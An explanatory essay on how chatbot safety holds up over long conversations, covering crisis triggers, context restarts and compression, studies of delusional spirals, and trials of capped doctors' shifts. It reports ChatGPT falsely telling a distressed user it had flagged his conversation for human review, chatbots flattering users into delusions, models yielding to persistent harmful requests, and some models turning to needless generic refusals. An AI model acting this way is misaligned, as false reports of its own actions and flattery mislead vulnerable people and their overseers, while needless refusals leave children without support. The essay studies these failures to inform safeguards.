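OpenAI has less excuse for what ChatGPT did next. When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that someone needed to report it to OpenAI. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) recounts that ChatGPT promised to "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Hours later, it told Brooks that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was marked for human review. None of this was true. ChatGPT could not request a review or see whether other software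 had flagged the conversation. ChatGPT was so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, wrote to the company to check.

A false promise of a handoff may be worse than no handoff, because a user who thinks help is coming may stop looking for it. Brooks kept looking and contacted OpenAI's support team directly, describing severe psychological harm and offering the transcripts. In its first personal reply, the team explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. He asked for the case to go to the trust and safety team or the lawyers, but he received a general message about chatbots making mistakes, and his explicit warning didn't reach anyone who could act on it.

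OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

### Privacy, secrecy and thresholds

A cap needs only a clock or a counter, but a trigger requires software to examine everything a user writes, and sometimes a stranger reads it too. Some people confide in a chatbot because no human is listening. If they learn that mentioning suicide may bring in a reviewer, they might stop mentioning it, and the trigger would no longer detect that they are at risk.

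Companies can limit the loss of privacy by collecting and sharing less. Trusted Contact is optional and sends no transcripts, and safety summaries expire. Singh and Garofalo would also ban companies from using these conversations for advertising, or for training models without explicit consent that users can withdraw. For business customers, OpenAI is testing a system called Private Safety Processing. CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* reports that automated systems look for risks across several interactions or a long agent task, and OpenAI receives a signal about the type of activity. That signal may be enough to investigate a customer's account, but it is much less useful to a reviewer who has to decide within an hour whether to message someone's sister. A handoff to a person will therefore always involve some loss of privacy.

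Triggers are also hard for outsiders to inspect. Publishing exactly what sets one off would help people evade it, but if a company publishes nothing, users can't tell whether the trigger works, and the company chooses which results they see. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. The youth institute's test shows that outsiders can still learn something by posing as users, although this reveals missed cases more easily than false alarms. Singh and Garofalo propose a more thorough approach, in which companies record when a system detected risk, what it tried and where it failed, so that independent reviewers can examine the failures.

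The company's freedom to choose its own threshold is a more serious problem. False alarms annoy customers and take up reviewers' time, while most missed cases never become public, so a company has a financial reason to set the threshold high. A company acting in good faith can also set it too high. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, says about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. In February 2026 the same person carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people.

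Later that month O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Reviewers had not found the credible and imminent planning that the company then required before contacting the police. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may never tell ChatGPT the target, method or time of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria. The software had detected the user and humans had reviewed the case, so OpenAI's criteria determined whether it contacted the police. OpenAI later discovered that the user had a second account despite the ban.

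Judging the threshold by this case alone would be unfair. A lower one would also send the police to people who were writing fiction or venting anger, and nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Companies also choose their own turn limits, and Microsoft raised Bing's from 5 turns to 20 in about six weeks. Bing's users could see that change, but the public learned about OpenAI's threshold only after a mass shooting.

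Lawmakers could take the choice of threshold away from companies by requiring every trigger to catch a minimum share of dangerous conversations, with a limit on false alarms, in a test that an independent body designs and runs. They couldn't write a single score into law as they can with a limit on hours, because 0.8 from one company's classifier may mean something quite different from 0.8 on another's. Georgetown Law (2025) has proposed audits, independent evaluation and public disclosure for the related problem of chatbots that flatter their users. The same measures would let outsiders see where a company has set its threshold and how often the threshold changes.

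## The case for restarting the model instead of stopping the service

A hospital has to send a tired surgeon home because it can't refresh them mid-shift, but a company can return a chatbot to its starting state in about a second by giving it an empty context. Supporters of restarts therefore consider the comparison with tired workers misleading. They argue that if accumulated text makes the chatbot worse, the company should limit the text and let the user continue. Bing's five-turn cap already worked partly this way.

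Restarting also avoids two objections to the other positions. It doesn't cut off people who have nobody else to talk to, and a company that restarts sessions on a schedule needs no crisis detector and no reviewer reading private messages.

### What a clean context removes

Telling a model to ignore earlier messages works much less well than removing them. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, ran scripted conversations in which a user insisted more and more strongly on the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then tried various ways of undoing the pressure. The tests covered seven models and two sets of questions, for 14 combinations. A combination counted as recovered only if the model's answers returned almost exactly to what they had been without pressure.

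| What happened to the earlier conversation | Combinations that recovered |
|---|---|
| It stayed, and the user asked the model to ignore it | 2 of 14 |
| It stayed, and the user admitted being wrong | 2 of 14 |
| It stayed, and the model had to check its own answer | 3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaced it | 11 of 14 |
| A reconstruction of the factual task replaced it | 12 of 14 |
| The software deleted it | 14 of 14 |

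In five of the worst-affected combinations, asking the model to ignore the pressure still left the wrong answer 46 percentage points more likely than normal. Deleting the most insistent message reduced this to 41 points, and only deleting all of the pressure brought it close to zero. The models were small and are now old, so the ranking of the remedies is more informative than the exact figures.

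The assistant's own replies can also cause problems. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) presents a method for reducing the accuracy loss that Laban and colleagues measured when users explain a task bit by bit. A second model lists what the user wants, using only the user's messages. It then checks the assistant's work against the list, and the software replaces the conversation with the list and the work that passed. On coding problems chosen for their difficulty, this raised the success rate from 16 to 64 percent.

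When the second model could also see the assistant's replies while writing the list, results on two of three tasks were worse than with no intervention. Telling it to ignore the replies didn't fix this. An assistant that has spent hours agreeing with someone is therefore a poor choice to summarise the conversation.

But software can't always discard the assistant's side of the conversation. If a user asks for a change to "the second paragraph," the assistant needs the draft. In a test of agents that use tools, removing all the assistant's messages cut the success rate to zero, because the results of earlier actions were recorded nowhere else. The more careful method avoided this failure but never did better than keeping the full history.

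### Four ways to limit the context

The most thorough method is to open a new session with a handoff note. Anthropic has done this with coding agents, giving each new agent a structured record of what the previous one had done and what should come next. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model tended to finish work too early as the context filled up, and summarising within the same session didn't fix this. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". Restart schedules may therefore need loosening as models improve, as Bing's cap did. However, this evidence concerns unfinished software rather than flattery or delusions.

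A second method compresses old turns automatically while the conversation continues. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MT-OSC*, describe a version that works in the background:

1. After turn 4, a separate model called the condenser rewrites the first four turns as one short exchange. Its instructions contain worked examples of when to keep the user's exact words, when to merge messages and when to drop them.
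2. The user and the assistant complete turn 5 with the full history, so nobody has to wait for the condenser.
3. From turn 6, the assistant reads the short exchange, turn 5 and the new message.
4. After turn 7, the condenser merges the short exchange with turns 5 to 7, and then repeats this every three turns.

A simple rule, called the decider, skips the compression when a conversation looks too dense to shorten safely. The rule applies when the user has supplied more than 1,000 tokens over four turns and the assistant's replies share more than a fifth of their new vocabulary. Without it, scores on a table-description task fell by half.

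Singh and colleagues tested the method on 752 conversations of 4 to 12 turns, drawn from ten datasets. On maths problems, compression cut the history by 72 percent, and accuracy rose from 83.5 to 84.8 percent. On a test of recalling earlier parts of the conversation, accuracy fell from 94 to 92 percent. The overall difference across the ten datasets was not statistically significant. In a further comparison, all 13 chat models did somewhat better with compression in conversations of six or more turns. A company can therefore remove a lot of text without making the assistant noticeably worse at such tasks. The datasets don't measure whether compression makes an assistant less likely to encourage a delusion.

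Periodic grounding, which repeats key instructions at intervals, leaves the conversation history in place. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, tested it in 2026 with nine simulated users who pressed unsupported beliefs on a chatbot. Each user had three 12-turn conversations, one with periodic grounding, one with a single safety instruction and one with neither. Without seeing the instructions, two language models scored how far the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

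Grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). Compared with the single instruction, it made almost no difference (0.03 points, with an interval from 0.20 in favour of grounding to 0.18 against). So the pilot supports giving the instruction, but not repeating it. However, twelve turns may be too few for an instruction to lose its effect, and nine simulated users can't show what happens to a real person at turn 300. The judging also wasn't fully blind, because a classifier could guess the type of conversation from the chatbot's wording 56 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance.

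The fourth method changes the model itself. OpenAI found in July 2026 that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long agent runs. It trained a model to remember them better, and reports that the model stayed aligned for longer. If this works well, there is less need for restarts. But OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement, and the finding comes from agents working on tasks, so we can't tell how much it would help in a long conversation with a distressed user.

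### Restarting a medication conversation

Suppose a 67-year-old woman spends an afternoon asking a chatbot about her medicines. Most of the 60 turns are about pill boxes, side effects and an upcoming trip, but five contain information that later advice depends on.

| Turn | What the conversation contains | What can happen if the summary omits it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Penicillin once made her throat swell | The assistant may approve amoxicillin, which is a penicillin |
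| 11 | She takes warfarin, a blood thinner | The assistant has no reason to warn her about common painkillers |
| 19 | The assistant warned her not to take ibuprofen with warfarin | The assistant may repeat the warning, but only if it still has the fact about warfarin |
| 41 | She corrected her warfarin dose from 5 mg to 3 mg | Later answers may assume the wrong dose |
| 52 | She said that some nights she sees no point in taking any of it | A question about how many sleeping tablets are too many looks ordinary |

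After turn 60, the software opens a new session with a summary: "The user takes several medicines, including warfarin, and wants simple advice about timing and side effects." Everything in the summary is true. The user then asks whether she can take her husband's leftover amoxicillin for a toothache, with ibuprofen for the pain.

The assistant can still catch the ibuprofen, because the danger of combining it with warfarin is general medical knowledge. It can't infer the allergy. A careful assistant would ask about allergies before discussing any antibiotic, but a hurried user might skip the question because she already answered it at turn 3.

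*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured a similar difference in agents. Seven models never broke a rule while it was in their context, but they broke it 30 percent of the time after the software compressed the history. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules particular to one organisation, such as a spending limit. They rose by only 6 points for norms that models often follow without instructions, such as not revealing someone's social security number. The allergy is like the spending limit because a model can learn about it only from the conversation.

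Ordinary summaries are especially likely to lose prohibitions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries dropped 6 percent of users' statements about what to build, but 37 percent of their statements about what to leave alone. They suspect that a model writing a summary keeps whatever it needs to continue the task. A model can continue working without knowing about a prohibition, but it won't do the task correctly.

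Repeated compression makes the loss worse. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) used a standard summarising instruction to repeatedly halve the length of 20 sets of agent instructions. After one round, 53 percent of the safety rules survived, and after five rounds, 10 percent did. MT-OSC's longest test conversations allow three rounds of compression. On the same schedule, the penicillin allergy would have to survive 19 rounds in a 60-turn conversation.

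Zerhoudi and colleagues also built 200 medical scenarios from exam questions and official drug warnings, in which an agent had to either refuse or proceed. A model-written summary kept 81 percent of the safety facts. The agent chose correctly 92.5 percent of the time with the summary and 96.5 percent with the full text, which would mean four more wrong decisions in every hundred. Accuracy probably fell less than the share of facts kept because models have already learned many official warnings in training. That training can't supply a patient's personal allergy if the summary leaves it out.

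The obvious repair is to pin the critical facts, which means copying them word for word into every new context instead of trusting a summary to keep them. In Chen's tests, pinning about 47 tokens reduced violations to zero. In the medical scenarios, it raised correct decisions to 97 percent. (A crude cut that kept only the beginning of the text scored 98, so pinning beat the model-written summary but not every cheap alternative.)

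Software must first recognise which facts to pin, and people seldom phrase an allergy as an instruction. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' test, a language model identified every rule worded as a command but only 62 percent of those worded as plain statements, like "the patient is allergic to penicillin". The second figure rose to 90 percent when the model was instead asked whether losing a sentence could make some action unsafe. For medicines, the software could also show the user the pinned list and prompt them to add anything missing, much as doctors use checklists when they hand over a patient.

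One line in a conversation can change even the newest models' answers. *DailySafe* (2026) edited a single earlier message in 60 conversations so that a plan became either risky or safe. In one conversation, the user's vehicle was either too tall for a garage or short enough to fit. Four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, went along with the plan in 3 to 17 percent of trials when the message made it risky, and in 71 to 85 percent when the message made it safe. The models were right to respond to the change, but a summary that gets the vehicle's height wrong would mislead them just as easily.

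### Where restarts fall short

A summary can also carry errors into the next session. If ChatGPT had summarised its conversation with Allan Brooks halfway through, it might have written that the user had discovered a new kind of mathematics and needed help warning the authorities. The next session would then have begun with the delusion recorded as fact and the earlier doubts left out. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that summaries made a model more likely to answer but less accurate. In some of the failed cases, the summary had turned ambiguous information into a definite claim. Shnaidman's neutral summaries stated that nothing the user said counted as verified evidence, but 3 of the 14 combinations still failed to recover.

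Memory features can also undo a clean start if they load saved notes about the user into each new session. Switching memory off prevents this, but the chatbot then forgets useful facts such as a penicillin allergy. New York's new law for minors restricts a chatbot's use of health information from earlier sessions, so unless an exception applies, a 16-year-old would have to mention an allergy again after every restart, even with memory on.

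Some users who are attached to a chatbot's persona will restore it after a restart by pasting in old messages or describing how it used to talk. A study of chat logs found people doing this. Companies could make it harder, but they would then need software to recognise the old persona, and scheduled restarts were supposed to avoid the problem of detection.

The timing of restarts is difficult too. A restart every 20 turns is a cap on context, and the number can be as arbitrary as Bing's five. It would also interrupt conversations that were going well. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) suggests that changing a single assistant message might sometimes be enough. Doing so improved the outcome in 64 percent of a selected group of conversations that had gone wrong. But most of the messages the researchers tried changing made no difference, and a company would have to find the right one during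 the conversation.

Restarting the model does very little for a person in crisis. Hourly restarts might have made ChatGPT's replies to Jacob Irwin less flattering, but he could still have kept typing day and night. They could even have hidden the danger, because an empty context has no record that the person writing at four in the morning has been there since the previous day.

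## Whether AI behaviour gets worse as a conversation gets longer

A cap on length makes sense only if conversations become riskier as they continue. OpenAI said in August 2025 that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but may respond unsafely after many messages over a long period.

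To choose a cap, a company would need to know when the decline begins, how steep it is and what causes it. The cause is hard to identify because three things change together in a long chat, and a time limit does not distinguish between them. The context gets longer. Depending on its course, the conversation may also build up mistakes, flattery or a shared delusion. The user may be getting tired, manic or more deeply convinced.

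Each cause calls for a different remedy. If length alone makes behaviour worse, software can shorten the text the model reads. If the cause is the course the conversation took, the company has to remove or correct the bad messages, however few there are, and can leave a long harmless conversation alone. If the cause is the user's state, the user needs sleep or another person, and changing the model's context will do little.

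### Accuracy falls by the second turn

The best-known evidence of decline comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took problems that models usually solve in one message and split the instructions over several turns. In one problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs that raise its value by 150 percent. In the split version, the user first asks how much profit Josh made, then gives the price, the repair cost and the increase one at a time. Another language model simulates the user and chooses which piece to reveal next. The assistant can attempt an answer at every turn and is scored on its best attempt, which should favour the split version.

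The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. They ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations, including those in which the model received all the instructions in one message. Splitting the instructions across several messages lowered scores by 39 percent on average. GPT-4.1's score for database queries, for example, fell from 93 to 46.

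They ran each problem ten times, which let them divide this loss into two parts. A model's ability is its score on a good run, at the 90th percentile. Its unreliability is the gap between that score and its score on a bad run, at the 10th percentile. Ability fell by only 16 percent, while unreliability rose by 112 percent. The models could still solve most of the problems, but success on a given attempt depended much more on luck.

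When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models recovered to 95 percent of their original scores. The rewording had therefore done little damage, and most of the loss came from spreading the information over several turns.

This decline comes early in the conversation, unlike human fatigue, which sets in after many hours of steady performance. In a smaller experiment, the researchers divided the same instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs was 19 points with the whole instruction, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. GPT-4o mini's gap stopped widening after three pieces. These instructions were unusually complex, which may have exaggerated the early drop. Even so, a limit on conversation length would have to be one turn to avoid the problem.

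The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a complete answer too early and then keep relying on it after the user had supplied new facts. Warning them that information would arrive gradually raised scores by only about 1 percent. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found the same weakness in ordinary chats. It used a model to classify 150 real conversations and found that earlier replies had contaminated later ones in about 14 percent of turns. For example, when a user introduced a new location in a story, the assistant confused it with an old one.

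Newer models have improved somewhat. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards and found a 33 percent drop. On Python programming, some models lost only 10 to 20 percent. The team advises having the model summarise all the requests, then continuing in a new chat that starts with the summary.

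Nearly all the tasks in the original experiment fitted within 8,000 tokens, and all needed fewer than 20,000, so length itself can't explain much of the loss. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested length more directly. It hid a sentence in irrelevant text, asked a question that the sentence answered, and changed only the amount of text around it. The 18 models became less reliable as the text grew, and they got worse faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less alike in meaning. Adding even one misleading sentence also reduced accuracy.

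Length therefore has some effect of its own, at least on models from mid-2025. Chroma works on software that retrieves information for AI models, so it benefits if companies worry about long contexts. Finding a fact in a collection of essays is also a very different task from responding well to someone in distress.

### Safety under persistent pressure

Salmani and Lewis (September 2026) tracked safety over much longer exchanges in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They tested three open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and an automated classifier judged each reply safe or unsafe.

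The paper measures "depth" in single messages, starting from zero. Depth 11 is therefore the assistant's 6th reply, and depth 101 is its 51st.

| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
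| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Averaged over the six rows, the safe rate fell by 47 points between the 1st and 6th replies, and by only 19 more over the next 45 replies. Bing's original limit of five turns would have prevented some of the early fall, but its later limit of 20 would have taken effect after most of the fall had already happened.

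The figures could look like this even if the models' safeguards did not weaken with every turn. Suppose a model's first reply is safe 96 percent of the time, and it then has a constant one-in-eight chance of giving in at each later attempt and never returns to safe replies once it has. Its safe rate would fall to 49 percent by the 6th reply, almost exactly the average in the table. A cap would still help by limiting the number of attempts, unless the user could continue in a new session.

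The simulated user's messages generally became milder as the conversations continued, but the assistant's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and concessions, which stay in the context, make further concessions more likely. However, a mild follow-up can still pursue the original goal, so the wording of the latest message is an imperfect measure of the pressure on the assistant.

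Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these explanations, because the text, the number of repeated requests and the assistant's own concessions all grew together. A useful comparison would be a user who spends 50 turns discussing recipes and then asks about weapons for the first time. If the model refused as reliably as it does at the start of a conversation, length would not be the problem. The study also covers only two requests and relies on one automated judge. Its user is hostile and never gives up, so the study is a poor guide to how a model treats someone who is lonely or frightened.

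*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) reports a different result from a gentler test, in which a model played a child aged 7 to 11 who asked five questions in a row. Across 100 scenarios, smaller or older models generally got worse over the five turns, but stronger ones, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, changed little. Where quality fell, it was mainly because replies turned into generic refusals and became less supportive, not because they contained more harmful material. A longer conversation can therefore make a model unhelpfully cautious as well as too permissive. Five turns are too few to rule out a decline over an evening of use.

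### Nineteen people's chat logs

Simulations can't show how people behave over months. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses chat logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them contacted through the Human Line support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and every user's logs showed signs of delusional thinking. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o.

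The longest conversation had 5,067 messages, but the median had only 14, or about seven turns. Half of the conversations would have ended before reaching an eight-turn cap. The heaviest user had 984 conversations over 583 days and averaged about 208 messages a day. A session cap would have interrupted that user many times, but it would hardly have deterred them from starting another conversation, since they had already started hundreds.

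The median can also mislead in the other direction, because the longer half of the conversations contained more than 90 percent of the messages. Five users supplied only one conversation each, and four of those conversations had more than 400 messages. A low cap on session length would have broken up most of this activity. Whether that would have reduced the harm depends on what users carried into the next session, such as pasted text that restored the chatbot's persona.

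For 12 of the 14 users with more than one conversation, the longest came in the first half of their history. If conversations simply got longer as delusions deepened, the longest would tend to come later. The 5,067-message conversation was among that user's first few, and more than 300 followed it. Some people may have used the chatbot less after a crisis, so this doesn't prove that the long early conversations were harmless. But it does mean that the length of the current session is a poor measure of how far a delusion has progressed.

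Moore and colleagues also found that the rest of a conversation was more than twice as long, on average, after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. It was more than 50 percent longer after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient.

Declarations of love may keep people talking, but people who are already attached to a chatbot may both talk longer and invite such declarations. If a model's safeguards weaken during a long conversation, it will also make more of them later on. In the logs, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest in the three messages after the user had done so.

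The statistical method can't show whether romantic replies keep users talking. It compares messages at the same relative point in their conversations, so a message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages after it, while one halfway through a 10-message conversation has only five. Anything more common in long conversations will therefore seem to predict more remaining messages, even if it never persuaded anyone to stay. A company could find out by blocking romantic replies for a random half of its users and checking whether their conversations became shorter. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots stop producing such messages regardless.

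The sample has a more basic limitation. It contains only people who reported harm, so it can't show how often long conversations go well.

### Replaying the conversations on newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, then used these logs to test newer models. The researchers took 589 passages of up to about 20 messages from the conversations of 18 of the users. At each user message, they gave a newer model the original conversation up to that point and scored its reply. Every test used the original transcript, so the newer model's replies never influenced what followed.

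This design varied the amount of history while keeping the user's latest message the same. With the short history, 30.0 percent of responses to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts failed to discourage self-harm. Adding the preceding 350 messages raised the rate to 41.1 percent. Cutting a very long history down to its last few messages would therefore have prevented about a quarter of the failures. The rest would have occurred even with the short history, which many session caps would allow.

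The researchers also tried to separate the effect of the history's length from that of its content, using a statistical model that accounted for how often the original chatbot had already behaved in the same way. In this model, each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship-building behaviour, such as declarations of affection, by about 6. Discouragement of harm fell by about 4 points. Length had no clear effect on flattery or on helping with harm.

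This is the best evidence that longer histories make replies worse in conversations of this kind. But the extra messages came from the same troubled conversations, and even after accounting for one behaviour, other content in them could have affected the replies. Adding 350 messages about an unrelated topic, such as gardening, might have had a smaller effect or none.

The newer models did much better overall, though not on every measure. The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviours in 86 percent of the relevant replies, but part of the improvement is an artefact, because the researchers had picked passages in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they reran GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, it showed these behaviours in 50 percent of replies. It is fairer to compare that figure with GPT-5.4's 16 percent. GPT-5.4 also discouraged harm in 63 percent of the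 replies scored on that measure, compared with 25 percent in the original transcripts. However, Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship-building behaviour in 27 percent of replies, about twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

A replay places a newer model in the middle of a conversation that an older one helped to derail. Had the newer model been there from the start, it might have challenged the delusion at turn 3 and kept the conversation from reaching that point, so the test may overstate the risk from newer models. The test may also understate that risk, because the replays left out the memory features and other settings of real chatbots.

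OpenAI's own results are more favourable. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, according to the company, an updated GPT-5 was more than 95 percent reliable in longer, harder conversations. That figure came from a different test, so it doesn't contradict the replays, which show what can happen in conversations that have already gone badly wrong. The figure suggests that a model can keep most of its safeguards in the kinds of long conversation its maker has prepared for.

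OpenAI has since tested risks that build up across separate conversations, which a session cap can't address. In May 2026 it reported that safety summaries and related updates had improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses in such cases by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and 52 percent for harm to others.

### How a delusion can sustain itself

If a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's beliefs, a conversation can get worse even when the model's safeguards don't weaken. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 390,447 messages from 19 users, a nearly identical collection of logs. A language model marked whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much each message that did so raised the odds of another, and how quickly the effect faded.

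| Influence | Time for half the effect of one message to fade | Average effect on the odds of another delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.5 chatbot messages | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 user messages | 1.5 times |
| User on their own later messages | 2.4 user messages | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.5 chatbot messages | 3.0 times |

The average effects include the influence of all earlier messages. A single delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded almost immediately. The chatbot's influence on itself faded more slowly, so the effects of its repeated endorsements accumulated. Even if the user introduced a delusion, the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies did more to keep it going than the user's messages did.

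The researchers also fitted a version of their model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user, and it explained the data significantly worse. This is evidence, though not proof, that the chatbots did more than echo people whose delusions would have developed the same way anyway. Something outside the text could still have affected both sides of the conversation. A worsening manic episode, for instance, could make a user's messages more delusional for days, whatever the chatbot wrote. Delusional topics also tend to last for many messages, which would make the chatbot seem to influence itself even if each reply depended only on the topic.

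Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, studied the same kind of loop with a mathematical model. Their imaginary user is perfectly rational and begins undecided about, say, whether vaccines are safe. In each round:

1. The user states an opinion. The more strongly they believe something, the more likely they are to state it.
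2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A flattering chatbot reports, or invents, whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated.
4. The user updates their belief by the rules of probability, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each piece of evidence multiplies the user's odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in one direction or the other. To become 99 percent sure of something false, the user needs odds of 99 to 1. Since 1.5 to the power of 11 is about 86 and 1.5 to the power of 12 is about 130, false evidence has to outnumber true evidence by 12 pieces, so a spiral in this model takes at least 12 rounds. The researchers chose the settings arbitrarily, so 12 has no special meaning for real chatbots, but the model shows how a danger can take time to develop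 even when the chatbot behaves the same way throughout.

Researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of flattery. Almost no simulated users became 99 percent sure of a falsehood when the chatbot was impartial, but half did when it flattered them in every reply. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning users about flattery also helped only partly.

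The two studies point to different remedies. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, the chatbot needs no memory and everything that builds up is in the user's mind, so clearing the context would change nothing and a cap would only postpone the next round. According to Mehta and colleagues, the strongest effect builds up in the chatbot's own text, which a restart would remove. The Mehta estimates deserve more weight on this point because they come from real conversations, but they describe 19 severe cases that mostly involved an older model. The simulated user also never forgets anything or asks a friend, while a real user could do both during a break.

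### The user's own state

How safely a model replies can depend more on what the user believes than on how distressed they are. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared simulated conversations in which users were distressed and delusional with matched ones in which they were only distressed. Among the open models' replies that validated the user, 73 to 81 percent were unsafe in the delusional conversations, compared with 28 to 38 percent in the distress-only ones. Because the conversations were matched, their length can't easily explain the difference. The smaller open models often failed to step in when a user expressed distress as part of a delusion. GPT-5.5 did better in representative exchanges, expressing sympathy without endorsing the belief.

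A time limit could more plausibly protect users' sleep than any other part of their state, but none of these studies measured sleep. Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses or records of mental-health outcomes, and simulated users don't get tired. The evidence that hours of chatting are dangerous because they replace sleep therefore comes from news reports, lawsuits and what is known about sleep in general.

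Some researchers already have data they could use to test whether delusional messages become more common the day after a night on which a user barely stopped typing. ChatGPT's official exports record when each message was sent, so researchers could identify those nights. They could also check whether the pattern holds when the user spread the night's messages over many short sessions.

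## What happened when doctors' shifts were capped

Limits on chatbot sessions are so new that there is little evidence about their effects. But American hospitals have worked under limits on trainee doctors' hours since 1989, and researchers have tested some of those limits in randomised trials. These trainees, called residents, have finished medical school and are learning a specialty while they treat patients. First-year residents are also called interns.

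Libby Zion died in a Manhattan hospital in March 1984 while tired residents were looking after her. *Finding the elusive balance between reducing fatigue and enhancing education* describes her death as the tipping point for reform. New York State began restricting residents' hours in 1989, and other states followed. In 2003 the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits training programmes nationally, set limits of 80 hours a week and 30 hours in a row. In 2011 it cut the longest shift for interns to 16 hours. It dropped that cap in 2017, so interns can again work for 24 hours, plus up to four more to finish their work.

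The current rules, ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), keep the limits of 80 hours a week and 24 hours a shift. Residents can stay up to four more hours for tasks such as handing over patients, but they can't take on new patients in that time, and they must have at least 14 hours off after a 24-hour shift. A resident who has handed over everyone else may choose to stay with one severely ill patient, but those hours count towards the 80. ACGME no longer uses the term "duty hours", because some people may have concluded that a resident's duty to leave on time came before their duty to patients. In September 2026 ACGME posted a major revision of the requirements for comment, with a proposed start date of July 2028.

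### The same idea with and without an extra doctor

The strongest evidence for shorter shifts comes from intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004) compared two interns' schedules in *Effect of reducing interns' work hours on serious medical errors*. On the traditional schedule, every other shift lasted 24 hours or more. The alternative removed those shifts and reduced weekly hours. Observers followed the interns continuously, and two doctors who didn't know which schedule an intern was working rated each incident.

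Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the shorter one, so the rate was 36 percent higher with long shifts. A patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day. The relative gap was widest for serious diagnostic errors, at 18.6 against 3.3.

But the hospital also increased the number of residents in the units from three to four during the shorter schedule, so that each doctor's daily workload stayed the same. The results therefore don't show what happens when a hospital shortens shifts without adding doctors.

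*Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) reports on ROSTERS, a larger trial in which workload changed. Six paediatric intensive care units took part between 2013 and 2017. Each used one schedule for a year and the other for the next, in random order. The researchers collected data only in the last eight months of each year, after staff had settled in.

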